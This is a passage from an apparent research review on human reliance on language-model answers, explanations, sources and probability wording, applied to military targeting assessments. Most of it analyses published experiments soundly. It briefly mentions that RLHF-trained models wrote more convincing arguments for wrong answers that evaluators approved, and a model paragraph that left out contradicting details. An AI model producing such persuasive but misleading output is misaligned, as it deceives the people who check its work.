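Kim and colleagues ran an experiment on explanations, separate from the medical experiment on hedges. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Everyone saw answers from an invented system called Theta, half of which were wrong. Some answers stood alone, while others came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. Every participant saw every combination.

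In the table below, d′ (discrimination) and c (more negative means readier to accept) are rough estimates from the group averages.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

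In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because of how the experimenters chose the questions. They started with 32 and kept the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more likely than the right ones. They did this to imitate people asking about things they don't know, but it makes the acceptance rates a poor guide to ordinary questions.

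When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by nearly 5. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Under a signal detection interpretation, explanations made people more willing to accept answers but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People often cite this result as evidence of overreliance, but the effect on wrong answers is modest, partly because people already accepted 78 percent of them, which left limited room for an increase. If Theta had been right 80 times in 100 and people had behaved the same way, explanations would have led them to accept about nine more right answers and one more wrong one. Explanations would then reduce total harm unless accepting a wrong answer were more than about 9.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. In target assessment,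 accepting a wrong answer could well be more harmful than that.

Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. After each answer, participants could write a question or say that they were satisfied. They wrote a question 65 percent of the time when a wrong answer came with no explanation or sources, but only 28 percent of the time when it came with an explanation and no sources. The figures for right answers were almost the same (71 and 28 percent). Participants got no reply to their questions, so the experiment can't show whether asking would have helped them catch the error. Still, if an explanation leaves an operator with no questions about the compound, the operator won't learn about the haulage firm.

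#### More persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations make people more likely to agree with a language model. Marusich works at the US Army's research laboratory, but the 320 participants were recruited online and were not soldiers. They predicted whether a student would pass a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount, from a short table of facts about the person. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right roughly 67 to 76 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, all of similar length.

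The experimenters preregistered the prediction that more persuasive text would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect. Reliance tapered off with the extreme style, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off. In this experiment, including an explanation affected reliance more than making its style more persuasive did.

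Reliance rose but accuracy did not, even though people who follow a mostly accurate system more often should be right more often. An unplanned analysis suggests that this happened because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones, and explanations narrowed that gap.

People in this experiment could check every explanation against the facts in the table, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right. An operator who sees only the finished paragraph has neither advantage, so the effect could be larger for operators.

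### Sources and contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources had a more useful effect than explanations. Sources alone cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 percent and raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 76.9 percent.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a source ended up with the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them, and about 20 percent when the answer came without sources. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the comparison probably overstates somewhat how much the links helped. People who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer 63 percent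 of the time, even though the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

The small advantage among people who opened no links is harder to explain and may be due to chance. But several participants said that links made an answer more credible and that they took missing links as a warning. If readers treat links this way, links to irrelevant or invented pages could do harm. Kim and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

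People can be much more diligent about checking sources when somebody is watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people use ChatGPT on a video call and think aloud. The participants opened sources 64 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent in the main experiment, which was online. The two studies differed in several ways, so being watched may not fully explain the gap.

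The same 16 people also tried checking ChatGPT's answers by questioning it further. They did each task once freely, then again with suggested prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same answer the second time. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some became surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

#### Evidence beside the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence one click away in the same window, so readers did not have to leave the answer as they do with links. The 208 participants saw claims from fact-checking websites, each with a model's verdict, a percentage for the model's certainty, and two documents the model had used. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Participants then decided whether to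 use the verdict or do more research.

Participants named the evidence as the most useful source of information, whether or not the verdict was right and whether or not they had an explanation. They used the evidence less often when they had a prose explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. Because participants were reporting what they found useful, these results do not establish that the evidence helped anyone catch errors.

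Warren and colleagues first tried the task on a few people with no time limit and asked them whether each claim was true. Those people often read the documents and ignored the model. To get participants to engage with the model, they changed the question to whether the model's verdict was fit to use and set a limit of five minutes per claim. People seem to read evidence if it is in front of them, they have time, and their task is to find out what is true. A duty officer with a queue of assessments to approve works under nearly the opposite conditions.

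A wrong explanation may still mislead people who also read the evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the group given an explanation and passages took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than the group given only passages, so they were evidently reading the passages. When the explanation was wrong, they judged 43 percent of claims correctly, compared with 54 percent for the group with only passages. With 16 people per group, that gap could be due to chance.

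#### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues obtained for wrong answers contained a contradiction that exposed an error. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 percent of those with consistent ones.

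These contradictions were not randomly assigned. They occurred in three particular questions, which may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so it is unknown whether people would have rejected right answers with contradictory explanations too. Seven in ten readers still accepted an answer that its own supporting figures refuted.

Si and colleagues also found that people used contradictions to spot wrong explanations. When people with no passages to consult recognized that an explanation was wrong, about 41 percent of the reasons they gave concerned a contradiction. In one case, GPT-3.5 said it was false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then named the Massachusetts town where he died and the New York cemetery where he was buried.

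This cue helps readers only when the model writes badly enough to contradict itself. In the RLHF experiment described earlier, the trained model's arguments were more consistent, and evaluators approved more of its wrong answers. The depot paragraph contains no contradiction because the model left out the details that would have contradicted its conclusion.

### Arguments for and against

A designer could instead restore the conflict by having the model argue both sides. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this raised the share of correct judgments from 35 to 56 percent when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent when that explanation was right. Removing the verdict probably caused part of both changes, since readers of the two-sided version had to decide for themselves which side to believe.

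GPT-3.5 was right 78 times in 100. At that rate, for every 100 explanations, the switch leads people to disbelieve about 11 more right ones and believe about 5 fewer wrong ones. It is therefore worthwhile only if believing a wrong explanation is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as disbelieving a right one.

Readers of the two-sided version most often chose the side they found more convincing, but a model can argue the wrong side convincingly. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. In the supporting paragraph, the model simply repeated the claim, and in the opposing paragraph it correctly ranked him fifth. A reader with no other information had only two fluent paragraphs with different numbers to go on. In other cases the model failed to argue one side, which gave the answer away. A more capable model might fail this way less often.

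#### A comparison of five formats

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared two-sided arguments with the kinds of text that current systems display. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school, divided them into five groups of 25, and showed each person eight answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve, but easy enough that they could make some sense of an explanation. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

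One group saw only the answer. A second saw the reasoning trace, the long working text that the model DeepSeek R1 writes before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth read an argument that the answer was right, and a fifth read arguments for and against it. The estimates of d′ and c are again rough and based on group averages.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | d′ | c |
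|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that two-sided arguments are the only format that makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support part of this. People accepted wrong answers most often with one-sided arguments and least often with two-sided ones. Two-sided arguments also left people's general readiness to accept answers roughly unchanged, while one-sided arguments and traces increased it.

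The rest of the conclusion does not follow. People who saw a reasoning trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and they accepted many more right ones. Measured by d′, every explanation format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than the answer alone did, and the trace helped slightly more than the two-sided arguments. The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They mention this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge, but the abstract and discussion still present explanations as a source of false trust.

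The groups were also small. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments, so two percentages would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The percentages for no explanation and two-sided arguments differ by only 7 points.

Still, the comparison between one-sided and two-sided arguments agrees with the older experiment. In both, people shown two-sided arguments accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. If 80 answers in 100 were right, Palod and colleagues' figures imply that switching to two-sided arguments would be worthwhile when a wrong acceptance is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, close to the ratio from Si and colleagues. However, the diagram in the later medical experiment also gave claims for and against an answer, and it did not change how often people agreed. Two-sided arguments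 seem worth trying where errors are costly, but nobody has shown that they work reliably.

They also depend on what information the model has. A two-sided version of the depot paragraph would help most if the argument against mentioned the haulage firm. If an earlier summary had left out that record, the model could offer only general doubts, such as that trucks do not prove military use. An operator might then conclude that the case against was weak.

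#### Explanations that seem to show how the model got there

Participants also judged whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They thought it did for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments and 57 percent of the reasoning traces. But the one-sided arguments could not have shown how the AI reached its answer, because a different model wrote them afterwards, knowing which answer it had to defend. The traces did come from the model that answered, but Palod and colleagues cite research showing that traces need not reflect a model's computation.

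Many readers seem to make this mistake. In Kim and colleagues' study of 16 people, nine thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models flatly rejected the idea. An operator could make the same mistake with the depot paragraph, because the model may have added the reasons after settling on its answer.

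Readers judged answers less accurately when they found the explanation helpful. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. A staff that compared new systems by asking officers whether the explanations were helpful could end up choosing the most persuasive system.

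### When explanations help

These results make more sense if readers are weighing the effort of a check against what it might achieve. Biswas and Lin refer to research that treats the search for evidence as a choice of this kind. In simplified form, a check is worth making when

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check would reveal it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an operator thinks an assessment has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. Opening the original imagery takes ten minutes and has a 50 percent chance of revealing an error if there is one. The check is worth making if an error would do more harm than losing 100 minutes of work (10 / (0.2 × 0.5)). If a confident explanation lowers the operator's estimate to 5 percent without making the assessment any more accurate, that threshold rises to 400 minutes, and some checks that were worth making no longer seem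 worthwhile.

An explanation can also make an answer quicker to check. If the paragraph gives the score of 0.54, the operator can see the weakness in ten seconds, and the threshold falls to under two minutes. Similarly, the contradictory answer about Brazil gave both populations, so a reader could divide one by the other and reject the conclusion without consulting another source. "Imagery confirms military trucks" contains no figures that the operator could check this way.

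So an explanation should help when it contains details that readers can check against what they already know or have in front of them. The experiments loosely fit this idea. Si and colleagues' readers often said they trusted the explanation because they knew nothing about the topic, and quotations from the passages made it more convincing even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. On problems whose answers they said they knew at once, Palod and colleagues' participants did best with no explanation (80 percent correct). On problems they said they could not solve, they were right 47 percent of the time with the bare answer and between 51 and 59 percent with an explanation, depending on the type. These subgroups are small, and participants rated their own knowledge.

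The last result shows that the text helped some people who knew little about the problem, rather than simply misleading them. But they improved only from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better.

### Checking outside the laboratory

Experiments require people to make a decision about an answer, while people using chatbots for their own purposes can ignore it, argue with it or move on. Biswas and Lin looked at how users responded in the 368,644 exchanges described at the start. Users visibly questioned the answer in 28.7 percent of them, by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing what the chatbot had written, and carried on in the rest.

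The 71 percent is not a rate of overreliance, because the researchers did not measure whether the answers were right, and a user who carried on may have checked elsewhere. They used a language model to sort the replies. One person checked 200 examples of each kind of questioning and agreed with the model on about nine in ten, but nobody measured how many cases the model had missed.

Users questioned official-sounding language somewhat more than other language, the opposite of what we would expect if it lulled them. They asked for evidence and disputed answers more often when a response referred to research, reports or experts, included a disclaimer, suggested verifying the answer, or gave a written-out web address. The association with hedges was in the same direction but weak. After a response with a hedge, the odds that a user would ask for evidence instead of carrying on were 10 percent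 higher, and the odds of a dispute were 4 percent higher.

These associations are compatible with the experiments. A chatbot may cite experts and hedge more on disputed subjects, where users are inclined to argue anyway, and a user who has already asked for sources is more likely to get a link. Biswas and Lin adjusted for broad topic and response length, among other factors, but conversations within a topic as broad as "Seeking Information" can still differ in these ways. The data do suggest that wording has a small role in ordinary use. The features of the response predicted what the user would do next only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.55). The topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation predicted it a little better (AUC 0.59).

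Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70 percent of the answers. A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of that reflects differences between conversations. Within a single conversation, estimates of this effect ranged from slightly negative to about 8 points, depending on the method, so questioning one answer does not seem to make a trusting user sceptical.

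The task made a clearer difference. The most sceptical group included 14 percent of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 12 percent of those that began with a search for information, compared with 5 percent of those that began with a request for help with writing. People who ask for a draft may have supplied the facts themselves or be reading mainly for style. If officers behave the same way, they may question a model less when they ask it to write up the records on a compound than when they ask it whether the compound is a depot, even though the draft would also answer that question.

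## Experiments with cadets, officers and intelligence professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers or other members of the public, who have little practice in weighing reports and whose mistakes harm nobody. Officers and analysts might do better because they train for this kind of judgment, or worse because their organisations expect them to act on what they receive. Researchers have begun to test officers and analysts, mostly with advice far shorter than the depot paragraph.

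### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail.

Participants began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. In each, they saw a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to call it friendly or enemy. In roughly eight rounds out of nine, they then received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In the remaining rounds they received no advice, and their first answer stood.

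One sentence with each recommendation described the adviser as having either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as "still undergoing testing". The experimenters used the same wording for the algorithm and the human, and decided at random whether each recommendation was right.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts the first answer about half the time, so they probably switched to the advised answer in nearly half of the disagreements. The sentence about testing raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

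Horowitz and Kahn focused on how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. People who scored lowest had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer on an algorithm's advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people in the middle and fell to 16 percent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

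The curve shows reliance, but not necessarily overreliance, because it counts changes toward right and wrong advice together. Participants had also identified only 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 50, and someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by following a teammate's advice.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only rounds in which participants had advice from an algorithm and could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

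| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change answer when advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all these rounds, including those with right advice, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

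The counts do not show that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did, although Kahn and colleagues draw that conclusion from the last row, which they call algorithm aversion. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, cadets kept their answer in 229 of the 258 rounds with correct advice, or 89 percent. But they had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of those rounds they probably already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

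A rough correction makes the cadets look better and suggests that they, unlike the civilians, could tell good advice from bad. If the cadets were right at first in 77 percent of the rounds, as they were during practice, the algorithm would have contradicted them with right advice about 59 times, and they switched about 29 times, or 49 percent. It would have contradicted them with wrong advice about 199 times, and they switched 20 times, or 10 percent. For civilians, who got 52 percent right during practice, the same calculation gives switching rates of 20 percent for right advice and 35 percent for wrong advice.

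The estimates are uncertain because the test rounds had a time limit and partly hidden aircraft, which probably lowered accuracy. If the cadets were initially right only 65 percent of the time, the figures become 32 and 12 percent, a smaller gap in the same direction.

#### What the label told the cadets

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. For civilians, the rates were almost equal (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The overall switching rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice as high as those in its text, and the paper does not explain the difference, so the ratio between the cadets' two rates is safer to use than the rates themselves.

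Cadets gave more weight to the tested adviser, who had the better credentials, and Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration. But the experimenters varied the label independently of the accuracy of the advice, and advisers of both kinds were right about half the time, which is no better than chance on a two-way choice. Within the task, cadets therefore gained nothing on average by deferring more to the tested adviser.

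The cadets had no obvious way of knowing this, and responding to the label was sensible because, outside an experiment, a system that has passed extensive tests is usually better than one that has not. The result shows that cadets pay attention to credentials, but it cannot show that their reliance matches a system's accuracy. To test that, the experimenters would need to make the tested advisers right more often than the untested ones, say 90 percent of the time against 60, and measure how much more the cadets relied on them.

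A concern for operators is that training may make people more responsive to claims of quality, including empty ones. One sentence nearly doubled how often the cadets switched. A language model can easily write that its assessment "draws on validated imagery analysis", and a reader trained to look for validation may give that phrase weight without asking who validated the analysis.

#### Why the cadets did better

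Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions helped, though they accept that their design cannot prove it. Their statistical model provides evidence against the AI part of this explanation, because people with a stronger background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice either. The cadets followed it less than half as often as the civilians, although their average trust score was slightly higher (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1).

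The two groups were also tested at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and language models became widely known in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. But their own explanation of the results relies on exposure to AI protecting people from bad advice. If it does, three more years of exposure could account for some of the difference between the groups.

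Motivation may matter too. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course and earned a little course credit. The civilians scored near chance in practice, which suggests that many of them did not understand the task or were not trying. Adjusting for practice scores should remove part of this difference, but probably not all of it.

The cadets also lacked the experience of serving officers. Most were in their early twenties and had never worked on a staff or approved a strike. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and late-career officers.

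Most importantly, the cadets in the West Point study read a one-line recommendation with a credential, not a page of prose. It told them that an algorithm had identified an aircraft as friendly, with no reasons, hedges or account of the evidence, and they could compare the picture with a guide. An operator who reads the depot paragraph gets an argument and may never see the image. The study is good evidence that some future officers resist machine advice given without reasons on a task they can check, but it does not show whether they would resist the same advice if three well-written sentences supported it.

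### Strike decisions and wargames

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to an operator's work, using a replica of an AI system that helps select military targets. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

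This challenges the common assumption that soldiers will simply approve whatever a targeting system produces. Shereshevsky notes that legal and ethical writers often repeat that assumption without evidence, but also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

However, this result covers only approval rates, and a lower rate is a mistake only if the rejected strikes were justified. Personnel who approved fewer of the system's strikes may have been unfairly suspicious of it or appropriately careful. They may also have trusted the human officers too much, in which case a system they trusted as much would be no safer.

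Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap in approval between the system and the human officers. The abstract presents this as a benefit of explainable AI, meaning features that show users some of the basis for a recommendation, and reports that it promoted more thoughtful evaluations. But in the experiments on explanations, extra text made people readier to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. If detail has the same effect on soldiers, it could remove useful suspicion of the system along with unfair suspicion. The change in approval rates alone cannot show whether participants evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully or lost some of that useful suspicion.

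The study gives little reason to expect the initial aversion to protect an operator from persuasive prose. The replica system's disadvantage disappeared once participants had more to read, and language models provide supporting detail by default.

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes experiments suggesting that people may also sometimes ignore a decision-support system's data altogether. The experiments put participants in realistic simulations and recorded whether they used lethal force. Because most researchers in this field assume that people will give such data at least some consideration, the team called for more research on when people will trust it.

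*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) put 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams read that a new AI-enabled weapon had high or low accuracy and that its crew had more or less training, then set rules for using it. Neither the stated accuracy nor the stated training significantly changed their choices.

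The cadets, by contrast, responded to a vaguer sentence about testing. The tasks differ enough to explain this, because the cadets had little other information, while the teams had a long briefing and a crisis to manage. The wargame also had only about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Language models played the same wargame separately and gave the human teams no advice, so the study does not show how experts respond to model-written plans. However, the discussions the models simulated between players were of low quality and showed what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A staff that asked such a model to debate possible courses of action could receive a record of agreement reached without real debate.

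### Stated trust among senior officers

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior people. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare selected officers for high command, rated their trust in military AI. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, the survey produced nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample (officers who were easy to reach, not a representative selection).

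Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of something at once to estimate the effect of each. Every officer imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology, then rated nine randomly generated versions of it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The versions differed in nine features, including purpose, precision, human control, regulation, civilian deaths and soldiers saved. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

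| Feature of the technology | Average trust (0–1) |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

Moving from moderate to maximum precision changed trust by less than half a point on the original five-point scale. Civilian deaths mattered more, with trust falling by 0.31, or about one and a quarter points, from the lowest number to the highest. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems without a human who could be held accountable.

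These officers did not trust AI unconditionally, and their reasons look sensible. But they were responding to a survey that included how precise the technology was and how many civilians had died, and an operator usually lacks that information. Someone reading the depot paragraph doesn't learn the system's error rate and can't yet know the result of the strike they are about to approve. An officer could sincerely demand 95 percent accuracy and still accept an assessment that gives no accuracy figure.

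Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic-level decisions, but the scenario describes a technology used in a war for purposes such as strikes, communication and intelligence collection. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably carry over from tactics to strategy, and invites sceptics to test this with scenarios written for strategic decisions. The experiment also measures stated trust and does not vary the wording of any advice, so it provides little evidence of how much people rely on written assessments.

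A second survey, in November 2023, reached nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. These results are less reassuring about future officers than those from West Point, though people's answers about imagined weapons may not match how they act on advice.

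### How intelligence services put uncertainty into words

Intelligence services have worried about the wording of assessments for decades. In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled that in 1951 the office had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent.

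Kent proposed tying a small set of phrases to numerical ranges. The ODNI's analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), now do something similar.

| Kent's phrase | Kent's range | ODNI phrase | ODNI range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| – | – | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
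| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| – | – | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Vague words have caused trouble in real operations. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff used the word "fair" in judging the plan. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites an account of General Gray, who was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. Gray thought misreading "fair" was one of the key misunderstandings in the project.

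Readers may not interpret a probability phrase according to its official range. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built lists of phrases from evidence of how people interpret them. Readers understood these lists better than the ones in use at the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. An organisation that wants standard phrases should therefore start with how its readers already interpret them. It also needs writers who follow the standard, and the earlier measurements of GPT-4o's "very likely" showed that this is a problem with language models.

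#### Likelihood and confidence

The ODNI's rules also separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence describes how good the basis for that judgment is, including the quality of the sources. To prevent confusion, analysts may not state both in the same sentence.

An analyst could write about the compound: "There is a roughly even chance that the army uses it. We have low confidence in this judgment, which relies on one weak detection and a six-year-old database entry." Another analyst might also arrive at 50 percent, but after a month of good surveillance that produced strong evidence on both sides. The odds are the same, but one clear photograph could move the first estimate to 10 or 90 percent and would probably change the second very little. The commander can see from the low confidence rating that further checking may be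 worth the delay.

Psychologists who study confident speakers use "confidence" to mean how sure someone sounds, but in intelligence reports the word officially describes the sources behind a judgment. A language model can write "we assess with high confidence" just because the phrase is common in those reports. A reader trained in the official meaning may take it as a description of the sources, and so could be more misled than an untrained reader, who might hear only an assured tone. This is an inference from how the phrase is used, and none of the experiments in this section tests it.

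### Numbers and words in front of professionals

Many intelligence officials have preferred to express likelihood in words because they fear that numbers look too scientific. A 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq said that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". The Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 not to use percentages for likelihood.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this fear with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 online participants. They broke it down into three predictions about what happens when decision-makers see numbers in place of words:

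- They become more willing to support a proposed action.
- They react more strongly to the analysts' judgment, whether it favours the action or not.
- They become less willing to gather more information first.

Contrary to the fear, decision-makers who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more receptive to gathering further information. Confident prose seems to have the opposite effect on information gathering, since people who read confident advice or explanations tended to check less.

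This is probably the most useful finding here for anyone designing model-written assessments, because it concerns how professionals respond to the wording of uncertainty. It suggests replacing "probably" with a percentage. But greater caution is an improvement only if the action would have been a mistake or the extra information is worth the wait, since delaying a justified strike is also an error.

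The same study also found that when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task. Language models have a similar weakness, since the percentages they state have usually been too high. A percentage from a poorly calibrated model might make an operator pause, but it would still be inaccurate.

Friedman and colleagues also discuss a vagueness common in plans. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". The best available option may still be a poor one, and a president cannot learn from that phrase whether the chance of success is 80 percent or 20. US military doctrine similarly directs planners to find the action most likely to succeed but does not necessarily require them to estimate how likely that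 is. A language model that ranks three courses of action in confident prose can therefore satisfy the usual format while leaving out each one's chance of success, which is what the commander most needs to know.

#### Whether professionals can supply useful numbers

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* tested the objection that numerical probabilities mean nothing in world politics because nobody can distinguish a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent chance. The researchers took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them into broad categories like those behind common verbal phrases. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions contained real information. A summary that turns "62 percent" into "likely" loses that information.

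Numbers can also reveal disagreement. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, officials disagreed about whether he was there. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that the CIA's deputy director put the chance at 60 percent, while other analysts settled on 40. President Obama later described it as "a 55-45 situation". A model asked to condense those views might write that bin Laden was "possibly" there, which is true but hides the disagreement. A president who can see both estimates can ask each side what it knows that the other does not.

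Professionals are not naturally good at producing such numbers, but they can improve. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found them overconfident in their judgments of uncertainty. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. This is encouraging for people who judge assessments, but a gain measured right after training may fade by the time an officer reaches a headquarters.

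### AI-enriched intelligence in the British government

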